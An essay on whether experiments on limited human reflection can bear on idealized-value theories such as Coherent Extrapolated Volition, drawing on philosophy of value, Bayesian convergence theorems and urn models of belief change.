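# Whether experiments on limited human reflection tell us anything about idealized values

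## What idealized extrapolation assumes and what experiments observe

Idealized extrapolation means working out what a person or group would value if they had far more knowledge, better reasoning and more time to reflect than any human has. Some philosophers use the idea to define what is good for a person, or what is valuable at all. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue aims people would endorse, it is one proposal for what a very powerful system should do. The ideal limit is the set of values, if there is one, that this process would eventually reach and that further gains in knowledge, reasoning or reflection would not change.

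Researchers have observed only bounded reflection, in which actual people think with limited time, memory, information and skill. In one experiment, participants had to wait 15 seconds before judging a moral case. Theories of idealized values defer to the judgment of a self who knows every relevant fact, makes no errors and has unlimited time. Whether anyone can learn about that self's judgments from those of actual people depends partly on what the theories require, and they require rather different things.

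### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known alignment proposal based on idealized extrapolation is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). It starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his "volition" is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. The better-informed Fred differs so little from the real one that people hardly notice the idealization.

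Yudkowsky then imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what code this Fred would want a benevolent AI to have. This requires an enormous extrapolation, because Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps a better brain. Yudkowsky concedes that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs.

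Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies the idea to everyone, so the AI should act on what humanity would want under four conditions. The first is that we knew more, as in the case of the boxes. The second is that we thought faster, which Yudkowsky extends to include thinking better. For example, someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week of thought, see a way that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

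The third condition is that we were more the people we wished we were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes one day to be free of his hatred. Without it he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. The last condition is that we had grown up farther together. A model that extrapolated each person in isolation would miss the social influences that make people kinder.

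The word "coherent" means that the AI acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement depends on the strength and clarity of preferences as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak, confused preference in 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one in 10%. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability in what someone would want and "muddle" for self-contradiction. If there is too much of either, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down rather than guess.

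Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal on a reference site, gives a more everyday example. Nearly everyone might want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, even while they disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings to them. If extrapolated wishes agreed on nothing, Arbital recommends suspecting the method of extrapolation first, and looking for another notion of helping people only if every reasonable method fails. This is sensible engineering advice, but it makes the hope of agreement hard to refute, because a failure to find agreement would first be treated as a fault in the method.

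### Ideal selves in philosophy

Proposals like CEV often rest on a theory of value called idealizing subjectivism. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith formulates it, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain evaluative attitudes (such as desires, commitments or endorsements) toward it after some idealization procedure. The word "because" distinguishes this theory from realism, which holds that value exists whatever anyone's attitudes are. A realist could agree that fully informed people would all want what is valuable, but would treat their wanting it as a sign of its value rather than as what makes it valuable.

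The difference affects what an experiment could measure. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) answers a challenge from the philosopher David Enoch. People replace a watch's battery because the watch might be wrong about the time. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to fix. Enoch therefore asks why, if desires create value, we should improve a person's information before consulting their desires. Sobel replies that better information gives the person an accurate idea of what each option would be like. Someone who wants to discover a person's favorite ice cream will cleanse the palate between samples, vary the order and control for hunger, and can do all this without any view about which flavor ought to be the favorite.

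Sobel's tasting is a small experiment in idealization. If idealizing subjectivism is right, an experimenter can observe whether judgments change, and in which direction, but cannot check them against an independent truth.

Full-information accounts hold that a person's good depends on what that person would want if fully informed. Richard Brandt's 1979 version idealizes fairly little. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt imagines a procedure he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, vividly and at suitable moments, without evaluative language, rewards, induced relaxation or pressure from authority. Brandt counts a desire as rational if and only if it would survive this procedure.

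Sennett objects that the craving of an alcoholic who has lost family, job and friends might well survive Brandt's procedure. Brandt had accepted something close to this. He held that some desires take hold so early in life that no amount of information dislodges them, and so they pass his test. A laboratory could come close to running the procedure, but the procedure cannot distinguish a desire that reflection supports from one that is merely hard to change. Anyone who took a finding's survival through a week of discussion as proof that it would survive for good would face the same problem.

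Peter Railton goes further in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), an essay collection that opens with his 1986 paper on moral realism. He gives an individual, A, a counterpart, A+, who has unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and craves milk but doesn't know he is dehydrated. Lonnie's counterpart knows that milk would make him worse and clear fluids would help, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids.

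Railton's theory is an ideal-adviser theory, in which a person's improved self recommends something for the actual self and need not share all of the actual self's tastes. Railton does not expect every adviser to recommend the same life. He predicts more agreement where people are most alike, for instance in basic motives, and where they learn well from trial and error. He says he is in no position to judge whether these predictions are correct.

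Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that there can be no such adviser when the lives being compared call for different personalities. To appreciate from the inside both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, the adviser would have to be so changeable that they had no stable character from which to prefer either. In a review, Norlin (1995) thought that Rosati had found a vexing problem but had not shown the adviser to be impossible. Norlin added that the argument applies only to an adviser who knows everything there is to know, not to one who knows everything the person is capable of knowing.

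Zhuang (2025) continues the dispute in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, using the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign city and unaware of a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang asks how anyone could tell whether a fully informed David would want him to go. If observers must already know that music is good for David, the account is circular. If they infer the answer from his present tastes, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton wanted to avoid. If they infer it from tastes that only the informed David would have, the actual David may have no reason to care. Zhuang means this as a problem about value, but experimenters face a version of it too, because they can recruit only the actual David.

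Reflective equilibrium idealizes a process instead of a person. Someone compares their judgments about particular cases with general principles and gives up whichever seems less secure, until the two fit. Some philosophers treat the end state as evidence of what is valuable, while others think it determines what is valuable. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described his aim as superposing the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species and looking for what has the most coherent support among them. His wording allows for one person to have several equilibria.

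### What the ideal changes and what experimenters can change

These theories combine largely unrelated improvements. Telling Fred where the diamond is doesn't change his wish for a diamond, but removing his hatred of Steve changes what he wants. The amount of reflection in a study also combines different things, namely the time, information, discussion or training that the study adds compared with its control condition. Researchers can increase some of these much more than others.

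| Condition | In the ideal | What an experimenter can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | Every relevant fact about the world, the options and oneself | A few facts, a briefing booklet, or some days with access to experts |
| Logical consistency | No contradictions, and every implication in view | Whether people see that a handful of their answers conflict, and whether they may revise them |
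| Time | No deadline | Seconds to days by assignment; years mostly by comparing people who already differ in training |
| Memory and intelligence | Far beyond the human range | Notes, calculators and software aids; extra mental load, which makes thinking worse |
| Emotional state | Free of distorting moods, yet able to imagine each outcome vividly | A mood, or the vividness of a description, for minutes |
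| Social conditions | A long shared history of growth and argument | Who is in the group, how it talks and who moderates, for hours or days |
| The wish to be a different kind of person | The person has become who they wished to be | Which desires people say they disown; habits, through weeks or months of practice |

Time is the easiest of these to quantify. The extra week in Yudkowsky's banana example is about 40,000 times as long as a 15-second wait. Carlsmith considers a procedure in which ten copies of a person each think for a thousand years, and their combined thinking time is about 21 billion times as long as that wait. He raises it to argue that even this procedure looks arbitrary, since it could instead use a hundred copies or a billion years.

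Consistency is easier to study than it looks, because a researcher can address a single contradiction in one session. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, a kind of circle that behavioral economists have produced in experiments. One way to help such a person is to explain the circle and ask what they want now, which a researcher could also do. Arbital acknowledges that the answer might vary wildly with how someone explains the problem. A researcher could test this by giving different people different explanations.

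For memory and intelligence, experimenters can easily make people think worse, by hurrying them or having them hold a string of digits in mind while they judge, but it is much harder to make people think far better than they ordinarily can. A study that compares distracted people with undistracted ones therefore covers a range below normal human thought, while the theories are about a range far above it. The last row of the table is even harder to test. An interviewer can record that Fred wishes he did not hate Steve, but no experimenter can remove the hatred on request and ask him again.

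### From a patient human to "galaxy Joe"

How much these limits matter depends on how far the ideal self is from the present one, which Yudkowsky calls "distance". At short distance, the person would readily agree with the extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument, but the wish would then seem obvious. At long distance, the present person would find the wish incomprehensible.

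A modest idealization stays within the first two. Its ideal self is a recognizable human being who is patient, well informed, and has discussed the question with people who disagree. Participants in a deliberation study differ from this person only in degree. It is risky to infer the results of ten years of discussion from those of a weekend, but researchers could lengthen the discussion step by step and observe what happens.

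Carlsmith thinks that a creature with "full information", taken literally, would be more like a god than a well-read person. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a computationally optimal brain the size of a galaxy. When asked for his ideal world, galaxy Joe shows him intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something that the present Joe has no concepts to represent. Galaxy Joe says that it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe error. Carlsmith doubts that there is a fact, relative to the present Joe, about which of the two is right. The difficulty gets worse when he asks who chooses the procedure that produces galaxy Joe.

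A ratio of thinking times cannot describe this gap. If galaxy Joe's values depend on concepts that no participant could hold, we cannot predict them by extrapolating a trend in participants' answers. Evidence from human beings could still bear on his values, but only alongside an argument that some feature of human valuing would persist through every improvement, and any conclusion would depend mostly on that argument.

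Yudkowsky was also wary of such distant selves. If they would very probably place huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we cannot grasp, he thought this was a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Under this rule, distant selves' warnings count for more than their instructions, and positive guidance relies on nearer selves, about whom experiments are more likely to be informative. Later in the same essay, however, Yudkowsky moved the rule out of the core proposal and kept it as a possible addition.

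### Why the answer matters

Few people now propose building CEV next. Arbital itself presents it as far too difficult for a first advanced AI, but as a target that a project's members might agree on for their second. Recent alignment papers tend to reject the ambitious version and keep a smaller one. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, oppose training AI on aggregated human preferences and instead propose a fixed minimum standard of competence within the bounds of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They list the limits of CEV among the objections they need to answer. Yet they defend their standard as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to deal with. This is a fairly modest claim about the results of reflection, and surveys and experiments could test it.

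*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) proposes that AI support human flourishing without imposing a single idealized conception of the good life. Users would choose their own aims and could ask a system to help them act on their deeper goals day by day. The proposal keeps Yudkowsky's third condition, the wish to be a different kind of person, but does not require people to reach a common endpoint. It does assume that people's considered goals are steady enough to act on.

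CEV depends in part on the hope that human values would converge under idealization, because the AI may act only where extrapolated wishes agree. The question is whether evidence about people who waited 15 seconds, deliberated for a weekend or studied for years can bear on what idealized people would value. If it can, experiments that researchers have already run may count for or against that hope. If it cannot, the hope has never been tested empirically, and its supporters and critics are both relying on argument alone. The answer could well be yes for factual knowledge and no for superhuman intelligence, or yes for the patient human and no for galaxy Joe.

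## What convergence means and what a finite record can show about it

The hope behind CEV combines four predictions about what would happen under reflection. People would change their minds, eventually stop changing them, end up with similar values, and end up there whatever they happened to hear first. Someone could accept any one of these predictions and doubt the rest, and evidence for one may not support the others.

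### Four claims about reflection

Let V(i, t, p) stand for the values of person i after an amount t of reflection along path p. A path is the sequence of arguments, facts and experiences that the person meets. For simplicity, suppose that a single number between 0 and 1 represents someone's values on some question, such as how much weight to give to people not yet born. The gap between two people is then the difference between their numbers. The four claims are:

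- Change: for some t, V(i, t, p) differs from V(i, 0, p).
- Settling: for any margin, however small, there is an amount of reflection after which V(i, t, p) stays within that margin for good.
- Convergence across people: for any two people i and j, the gap between V(i, t, p) and V(j, t, p) shrinks to zero as t grows.
- Path independence: if paths p and q contain the same items in different orders, the gap between V(i, t, p) and V(i, t, q) shrinks to zero as t grows.

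When a person settles, the number they approach is their endpoint. Path independence means that every order leads to the same endpoint. An endpoint is only a candidate for the ideal limit, which has to withstand gains in knowledge and ability as well as more time.

None of the last three claims implies another. Suppose the students in a class hear one argument for eating meat and one against, and each permanently adopts the conclusion of whichever comes first. If they all hear the argument for meat first, they settle and converge, but they would have converged on the opposite view if the teacher had swapped the order. Now suppose Ann always ends up at 0.2 and Ben at 0.8, whatever order they hear things in. Both settle and neither depends on the path, but they never converge. Finally, suppose everyone's values follow the same endless cycle, ranking liberty above equality for one century and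 equality above liberty for the next, whatever anyone has heard. People agree at every moment and the path makes no difference, but nobody settles.

A stronger kind of convergence does imply path independence. If Ann and Ben end up in the same place whichever path each of them takes, then Ann's path cannot affect where she ends up, because two versions of Ann who took different paths would both end up in the same place as the same Ben. A researcher who gives everyone the same briefing in the same order can observe only the weaker kind, which the students also show.

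### Five hypotheses about moral argument

In the LessWrong essay *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, the author wants to set aside whether there is a moral truth and ask instead which moral values people would accept if they met many arguments and revised their values in ways that fit their own preferences about how to theorize. The author has a doctorate in the field but calls the essay a quickly sketched thought.

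The author's starting hypothesis is that moral reasoning is real, meaning that people can go through a series of arguments, endorse every premise, and arrive at radically different moral views that they are satisfied with. This requires much more than a change of view, since someone can shift slightly under social pressure without endorsing anything.

"Faultless convergence is possible" means that at least one series of arguments would convince everyone and lead them to the same conclusions. If participants in a study fail to converge, the hypothesis may still be true, because a series that nobody has tried might succeed.

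Uniqueness is the claim that there is only one such series. If it is false, people would also happily accept other series of arguments, which would make them diverge. Uniqueness is close to path independence, but it compares different arguments as well as different orders of the same ones. Semi-uniqueness is a fallback claim that, if several series would work, one of them best satisfies everyone's preferences about how to reason. Unification, the last hypothesis, is that someone could write the arguments down as a single intelligible process instead of a jumble of ideas. The author concedes that semi-uniqueness and unification are value-laden and must be stated more precisely before anyone could test them.

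The five do not include settling, meaning that people's views eventually stop changing. In the comments under the essay, one reader imagined arguments that take people from X to Y and others that take them back, all of which persuade even people who have changed their minds before. Everyone could then agree while moving between X and Y forever. Another reader asked whether everyone has to read the same words, or whether the series could branch like a choose-your-own-adventure book. Giving each person a separate path would make faultless convergence easier to achieve but less informative. A third reader worried that a superintelligent AI could find inputs that exploit people's weaknesses. If so, everyone's agreement might reflect the persuader's skill more than what people value.

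The answers would affect what the author wants AI to do. If moral reasoning is not real, an AI should help people get as much as possible of what they already want. If all five hypotheses hold, it should look for the one process of deliberation that everyone would like best. The author thinks psychologists could eventually find the answers. But psychologists observe the beginning of reflection, and most of these hypotheses are about where it leads.

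### Why a finite record fits any limit

Suppose a researcher follows a thousand people through 50 hours of reflection and measures their values without error. The record would still be compatible with any limit. For example, one rule that fits every observation is that people behave exactly as recorded for 50 hours, then cover half of their remaining distance to 0.9 in each further hour, so everyone converges to 0.9. Similar rules take everyone to 0.1, take half of them to each value, or make them all cycle forever. Rules like these could also be constructed to fit a larger sample or a record of 5,000 hours.

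The same is true of any prediction about the future, including the next sunrise. Astronomers can predict sunrises because they have good reasons for their assumptions about how the Earth moves. To predict the results of reflection, we also need assumptions about the process, and weak ones are not enough. For example, even if we assume that nobody's view moves by more than 0.01 an hour, a person could still cross the entire scale in 100 hours, and idealized reflection has no time limit.

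People's views may also fail to converge even if each change is smaller than the last. Someone who moved by 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 and so on, turning around at each end of the scale, would go back and forth forever, because these steps add up to an infinite distance.

### Two urns

A small model shows how much the futures of two identical-looking groups can differ. Each person has an urn containing one red and one blue ball. The share of red balls stands for their view, so everyone starts at 1/2. Each step of reflection adds one ball.

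In process A, the person draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball of the same color. This is Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory. It resembles reflection in which people tend to notice considerations that favor the view they already lean towards. In process B, the person flips a fair coin to choose the color of each new ball, so their current view doesn't affect what they encounter next.

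After one step, half the people in each process have two red balls and one blue, and the other half have one red and two blue. Their shares of red are 2/3 and 1/3, each 1/6 away from the average, so the variance is 1/36. The two processes have the same results at this point, so a before-and-after comparison of either one shows that people who used to agree have moved apart.

After n steps the urn holds n + 2 balls. In A, the number of added red balls is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to n, so its variance is n(n + 2)/12. Dividing by (n + 2)² gives the variance of the red share, n/(12(n + 2)). In B, the number of added red balls has the same variance as the number of heads in n fair coin flips, n/4, so the variance of the red share is n/(4(n + 2)²).

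| Steps | Variance across people, A | Variance across people, B | Expected red share if the first added ball is red, A | Expected red share if the first added ball is red, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.069 | 0.017 | 0.667 | 0.542 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.002 | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| In the limit | 0.083 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.5 |

Each person's share settles in both processes. In B, every share approaches 1/2 by the law of large numbers. In A, a person's expected share after the next draw always equals their present share. For instance, someone with two red balls out of three has a 2/3 chance of moving to 3/4 and a 1/3 chance of moving to 1/2, which averages out at 2/3. This makes the share a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 settles with probability 1. The limits in A differ from person to person and are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so people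 converge with one another only in B.

By step 10 the variance in A is four times the variance in B, so a longer before-and-after comparison can distinguish them, but only if the researcher knows how firm people's views were at the start. Suppose people in process A begin with four red and four blue balls instead of one of each. Their variance after ten steps is 0.015, close to the 0.017 of process B, so a single measurement at that point would hardly distinguish the two processes. The variance in A later rises to 0.028, while the variance in B falls to zero.

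Researchers can learn more by creating a random difference early on and seeing whether it lasts. If they make the first added ball red for a random half of the people and blue for the rest, the average gap between the halves starts at 1/3 in both processes. It stays at 1/3 in A, but in B it is 1/(n + 2) after n steps, which is about 0.08 at step 10 and 0.01 at step 100. With four balls of each color at the start, the gap in A is only 1/9, but it is still permanent.

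What an experiment finds also depends on the kind of early difference it tests. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, points out that the contents of Pólya's urn depend on which balls people have drawn, not on the order of the draws. Drawing red, red and blue leaves the same urn as drawing blue, red and red. Process A is therefore path independent by the definition above, even though early luck has a permanent effect. If researchers gave two groups the same arguments in opposite orders, they would find no lasting difference in A and might wrongly conclude that people's histories don't matter. They would find a lasting difference if they gave the groups different arguments at the start.

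Page also distinguishes history's effect on the next outcome from its effect on the long-run equilibrium. Which parts of the American West gained people in 1852 depended on where people had moved in the previous few years. But Page suggests that people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold strike near Sutter's Mill. In process B, a red first ball raises the expected share at step 10 but has no effect on the limit. An order effect measured at the end of a session could be temporary in the same way.

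### Views that draw together and later separate

Tracking an early difference over time can also mislead. In process C, people flip coins for the first 100 steps, as in B, so the two processes can't be told apart until then. By step 100 the variance has fallen to 0.002 and the gap between the red-first and blue-first halves has fallen to 0.01. Both changes suggest convergence. From then on, every new ball takes the color already in the majority, with a coin flip to break ties, and each person's proportion of red balls moves toward 0 or 1. By step 1,000 the variance is about 0.2, more than twice as large as it ever gets in A.

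A pattern similar to Process C's can arise even among ideally rational people. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies two people who see the same endless series of signals about which of two states the world is in. Both are Bayesians, meaning they revise their probabilities exactly as the probability calculus requires. In the standard model, each knows how often each signal occurs in each state, and they end up agreeing.

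Acemoglu and colleagues make each person very slightly unsure about what the signals mean. They prove that for any standard model, some vanishingly small uncertainty leaves both people almost certain that they will disagree substantially in the long run. In one of their examples, each expects to learn the truth but expects the other to dismiss the evidence as uninformative. Before then, their beliefs can be extremely close for long periods, because the first signals provide only coarse information, which both people interpret in nearly the same way. Later they start to use finer information, which they interpret differently.

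The paper illustrates how more evidence can change the meaning of earlier evidence. A university president hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work, so two more articles there strengthen a candidate's case for promotion. If the candidate had 2,000 more, the president would start to doubt that description. Moral arguments could work the same way. A principle gains support when it gives the right answer in five cases. But if someone can make it support any conclusion, people may stop trusting it, and they may differ about when to stop.

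Neither person in this model makes a mistake or runs out of time. People's views can therefore diverge after a long period of agreement for reasons other than their limitations, and in such cases idealizing the reasoners would not prevent the divergence.

### Contraction towards a fixed point

Researchers could extrapolate if they assumed that reflection is a contraction, meaning that each round multiplies the gap between any two views by at most some constant c less than 1. If every round applies the same contraction to everyone, further reflection leaves exactly one view unchanged, called the fixed point, and everyone approaches it wherever they start.

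Suppose each round changes a view x to 0.3 + 0.5x. Someone who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.4, then 0.5, then 0.55. Someone who starts at 0.8 moves to 0.7, then 0.65. Both approach 0.6, and after ten rounds they differ by less than 0.001. A researcher who knew the rule was linear could find the endpoint from the first person's first three views. The changes between them are 0.2 and 0.1, so each change is half the one before, and the remaining changes add up to 0.1, which brings the view from 0.5 to 0.6. If values worked like this, a weekend of deliberation might be enough to estimate the ideal limit.

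The assumption is very strong, however, because it covers all later rounds and all pairs of views, including those that no participant holds. Researchers could check whether gaps shrink among the people they study, but they would have to assume that the shrinking continues. Even in process B, which does converge, the first-ball gap shrinks by a quarter in the second step but by only about 1% in the hundredth, so someone who extrapolated the early rate would expect agreement far too soon.

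Some values may also not contract. Brandt allowed that some desires would survive any amount of information, and two people who differ in such desires will stay equally far apart in every round. Different people might have different fixed points, so each person's values would settle without the group converging. And in CEV, reflection improves the person who is reflecting. Once Fred is better educated and has lost his hatred, he would not apply the same rule to his values as he did at the start, so early rounds may be a poor guide to later ones.

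### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

A more famous reason to expect agreement is a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 about Bayesians with different priors, which are their probabilities before they see any evidence. Nielsen and Stewart state it clearly in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*.

Suppose that Ann and Ben receive the same growing stream of evidence, which would eventually answer every question they have probabilities about. Suppose also that Ann gives probability zero to everything that Ben gives probability zero (her prior is absolutely continuous with respect to his). Then Ann believes with probability 1 that the largest difference between her probabilities and Ben's will shrink to zero. If they give probability zero to exactly the same things, Ben also believes this with probability 1.

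The theorem concerns the limit and puts almost no constraint on what happens before it. In one of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, Ann gives a claim G probability 0.1 and Ben gives it 0.9. They both regard a coin as fair and unrelated to G, so they agree that the chance of a "match" is 1/2, where a match means that either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails. The coin lands heads. A match now requires G to be true, so Ann's probability for a match drops to 0.1 and Ben's rises to 0.9. They agreed completely about the chance of a match, and now disagree sharply after learning the same undisputed fact. But evidence about G could still bring them back together, so we can't infer from this disagreement whether they will agree in the long run.

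*Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg, 2025) shows that public information can also drive Bayesians persistently apart on every issue in a dispute at once. Evidence that the issues are aligned can do this.

The requirement about zero probabilities is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin lands heads in exactly 50% of flips in the long run, and Ben is certain the figure is 51%. Both think any finite series of heads and tails is possible, and their forecasts for the next flip are almost the same. Yet no series of flips will bring them to agree, because each has ruled out the other's theory. Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, prove that the requirement is essentially necessary as well as sufficient. They also show that the theorem depends on a technical assumption about how probabilities add up over infinitely many possibilities.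 Without it, two people can satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, start with compatible opinions and still disagree forever.

Nielsen and Stewart also consider what happens when the requirement holds only in part. They define a degree of absolute continuity, δ, between 0 and 1, and prove that Ann then gives probability δ to complete agreement with Ben in the limit and probability 1 − δ to complete polarization. The result can apply even when Ann and Ben agree about which finite bodies of evidence are possible and differ only about matters that no finite amount of evidence could decide. So even if people were ideal Bayesians, a record of what they consider possible in the cases they have met could not show whether the theorem applies to them.

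The theorem is about probabilities, so it doesn't show that people's values will converge. Two people can agree on every fact and still want different things. With enough shared evidence, Ann and Ben will agree about which box contains the diamond, and that Ann wants diamonds and Ben wants peace and quiet, but this agreement doesn't bring their values any closer.

The theorem therefore supports extrapolation mainly for wants that depend on factual beliefs, such as Fred's choice of box or Lonnie's craving for milk. A moral realist might apply it more widely by treating intuitions and arguments as evidence about a moral truth, but people would still need to agree on what the evidence means. Acemoglu and colleagues' two people meet the requirement about zero probabilities and eventually agree about the frequencies of future signals, but they still disagree about the state of the world that the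 signals are supposed to reveal. Similarly, people might agree perfectly about which intuitions everyone will have in every thought experiment and still disagree about what those intuitions show.

### The value of refining one's values

Decision theorists have long known that, under fairly broad conditions, free information cannot lower a rational person's expected utility. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar result for people who think harder about what they want.

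In their model, refining one's values means dividing an option into more specific versions and evaluating each. Suppose that someone's best option is a year abroad, which they value at 10. They expect that after more thought they would value either a year in a city or a year in the countryside at 14 and the other at 6, but they don't yet know which. The average is still 10, but after thinking about it they can choose the version worth 14. The better of two unequal versions is worth more than any average of them, so a person who thinks the versions might differ in value should expect to gain from finding out.

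The proof needs two main assumptions. The first, which London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle, is that the present value of an option equals its expected value after refinement. In symbols, U(A) is the expectation of q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the later values of the two versions and q is the later probability of the first version given that the person takes option A. This allows people to expect to learn something, but not to expect an option as a whole to look better or worse afterwards. The second is refinement uncertainty, which requires some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

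The basic theorem also assumes that thinking takes no effort. London and Mohseni show that if each refinement takes a fixed amount of effort and the expected gains shrink towards zero, a person should continue until the next gain would be too small to justify the effort. The person's values could still change a good deal with further reflection.

The gain is in expected utility as the person estimates it, so none of this implies that values settle or that people converge. The reflection principle is the property that makes process A a martingale. If it held at every later stage, given everything the person had learned so far, and if utilities were bounded, the person should expect their valuation of any given option to settle. Different people could still settle on different valuations, as in process A, where everyone settles but they end up spread across the whole scale.

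London and Mohseni's results on bargaining suggest that reflection can lead people to endorse the same action without making their values more alike. For example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange, and at first think they must split it or fight over it. On reflection, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so each can have nearly everything they care about. In the formal version, the expected gains are greatest when the two people's priorities are exactly opposed. This is encouraging for a proposal like CEV, which needs people's wishes to agree about what the AI should do, but such a deal isn't evidence that the arborist's and the baker's values were converging.

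The model covers only part of idealized extrapolation. London and Mohseni restrict it to more precise versions of a person's existing commitments, and set aside experiences that transform someone's preferences. It therefore applies to thinking about where to spend a year abroad, but not to Fred's change from hunter-gatherer to AI designer.

The reflection principle may also fail for actual people. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian*, another LessWrong essay, argues that people's beliefs often move in predictable directions as they sort into ideological camps, which would not happen if those beliefs followed a martingale. The same could be true of values. A student about to spend four years in a philosophy department can often guess which way their views will shift. The principle would require them to shift now if they trusted the process. Without that trust, they have no reason to treat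 their later views as an improvement, and London and Mohseni's theorem gives them no reason to expect a gain.

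## Arguments that limited reflection is irrelevant to the ideal

Evidence about how people reflect supports predictions about ideal reflection only with further assumptions. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that judgments made with limited thought are not evidence for or against any claim about careful or ideal judgment. They have developed this view in two debates, about how the public responds to philosophers' thought experiments and about whether moral disagreement would persist under better conditions.

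### The reflection defense

Philosophers often test a theory by describing a case and asking what we would say about it. Experimental philosophers put the same cases to ordinary people and count the answers. In a well-known 2004 study, Edouard Machery and colleagues asked students to suppose that the mathematician Gödel had stolen his famous theorem from a man called Schmidt. The students then had to say whether someone who has heard only that "Gödel" proved the theorem is talking about the thief or the real discoverer when he uses the name. Across two versions of the question, Western students at Rutgers University chose the thief an average of 1.13 times out of two, and students in Hong Kong 0.63 times. Other studies found that answers to famous cases vary with mood, wording and order of presentation, none of which seems relevant to the philosophical question.

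Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021), in *On Second Thought*, set out a common reply to such findings, which they call the reflection defense:

1. Judgments about cases matter to philosophy only if they result from careful reflection.
2. Experimental studies do not examine judgments that result from careful reflection.
3. So the findings of these studies do not matter to philosophy.

The second premise can be read in three ways. The weakest reading is that experimenters have not shown that their participants reflected carefully, which casts doubt on the findings. A stronger reading is that existing studies fail to elicit careful judgments but better ones might, which is a reason to run them. The strongest is that no study of this kind could ever elicit careful judgments, and only this reading makes experiments permanently irrelevant.

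Kauppinen (2007), in *The Rise and Fall of Experimental Philosophy*, comes close to the strongest reading. He calls people's survey answers "surface intuitions". He argues that philosophers are interested in "robust intuitions", the answers that competent users of a concept would give if they considered the case in sufficiently ideal conditions and responded only to what the words mean. One of his examples is a survey about a psychopath who says he knows that hurting people is wrong but doesn't care. Nearly 85% of the students surveyed said that he really does understand that it is wrong. This seems to contradict philosophers who think that nobody can sincerely judge an act wrong and feel no motivation to avoid it.

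Kauppinen would want to talk to the students first. A philosopher might ask them about a man who claims vegetarians have convinced him but feels no inclination to give up meat. If they doubt that he is really convinced, the philosopher can point out the tension with their answer about the psychopath and ask in what sense the psychopath "understands". An experimenter who did this would no longer be a detached observer, and Kauppinen thinks the experiment would have become the old Socratic method again. In the ideal version, infinitely patient people talk to a "Super-Socrates" who never misleads them, and their robust intuitions are the answers they give at the end.

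Ludwig (2007), in *The Epistemology of Thought Experiments*, bases his version on conceptual competence, the skill of applying a concept correctly. He reserves the word "intuition" for judgments that come from this skill alone, not from factual beliefs or guesses about what the questioner wants. He argues that people who share a concept have the same competence, so their intuitions must agree. He concludes that when survey answers differ, at least some are not intuitions.

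Ludwig compares surveys on philosophical questions to asking people in a park whether the series 0, 1, 2, 3, ... has more members than the series 1, 3, 5, 7, .... He expects that most would say yes. In fact, the two have equally many, because their members can be paired one to one. Nobody would consider the survey result a problem for mathematics. Experimenters could train participants to answer from competence alone, but Ludwig thinks this training would amount to an education in philosophy. He still sees some use for surveys, such as alerting philosophers to answers they overlook because of their own theories.

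### From concepts to values

Someone could adapt the reflection defense to idealized extrapolation as follows:

1. Only what people would value at the ideal limit matters.
2. No study elicits those values.
3. So the findings of these studies do not matter.

Theories that idealize without any limit imply the first premise. The second is true even on its strongest reading, since no experiment can study an idealized agent such as galaxy Joe. But the conclusion doesn't follow. Geologists have never drilled into the Earth's core, yet they learn about it from how earthquake waves travel. The argument also needs the premise that people's present judgments carry no information about their ideal ones.

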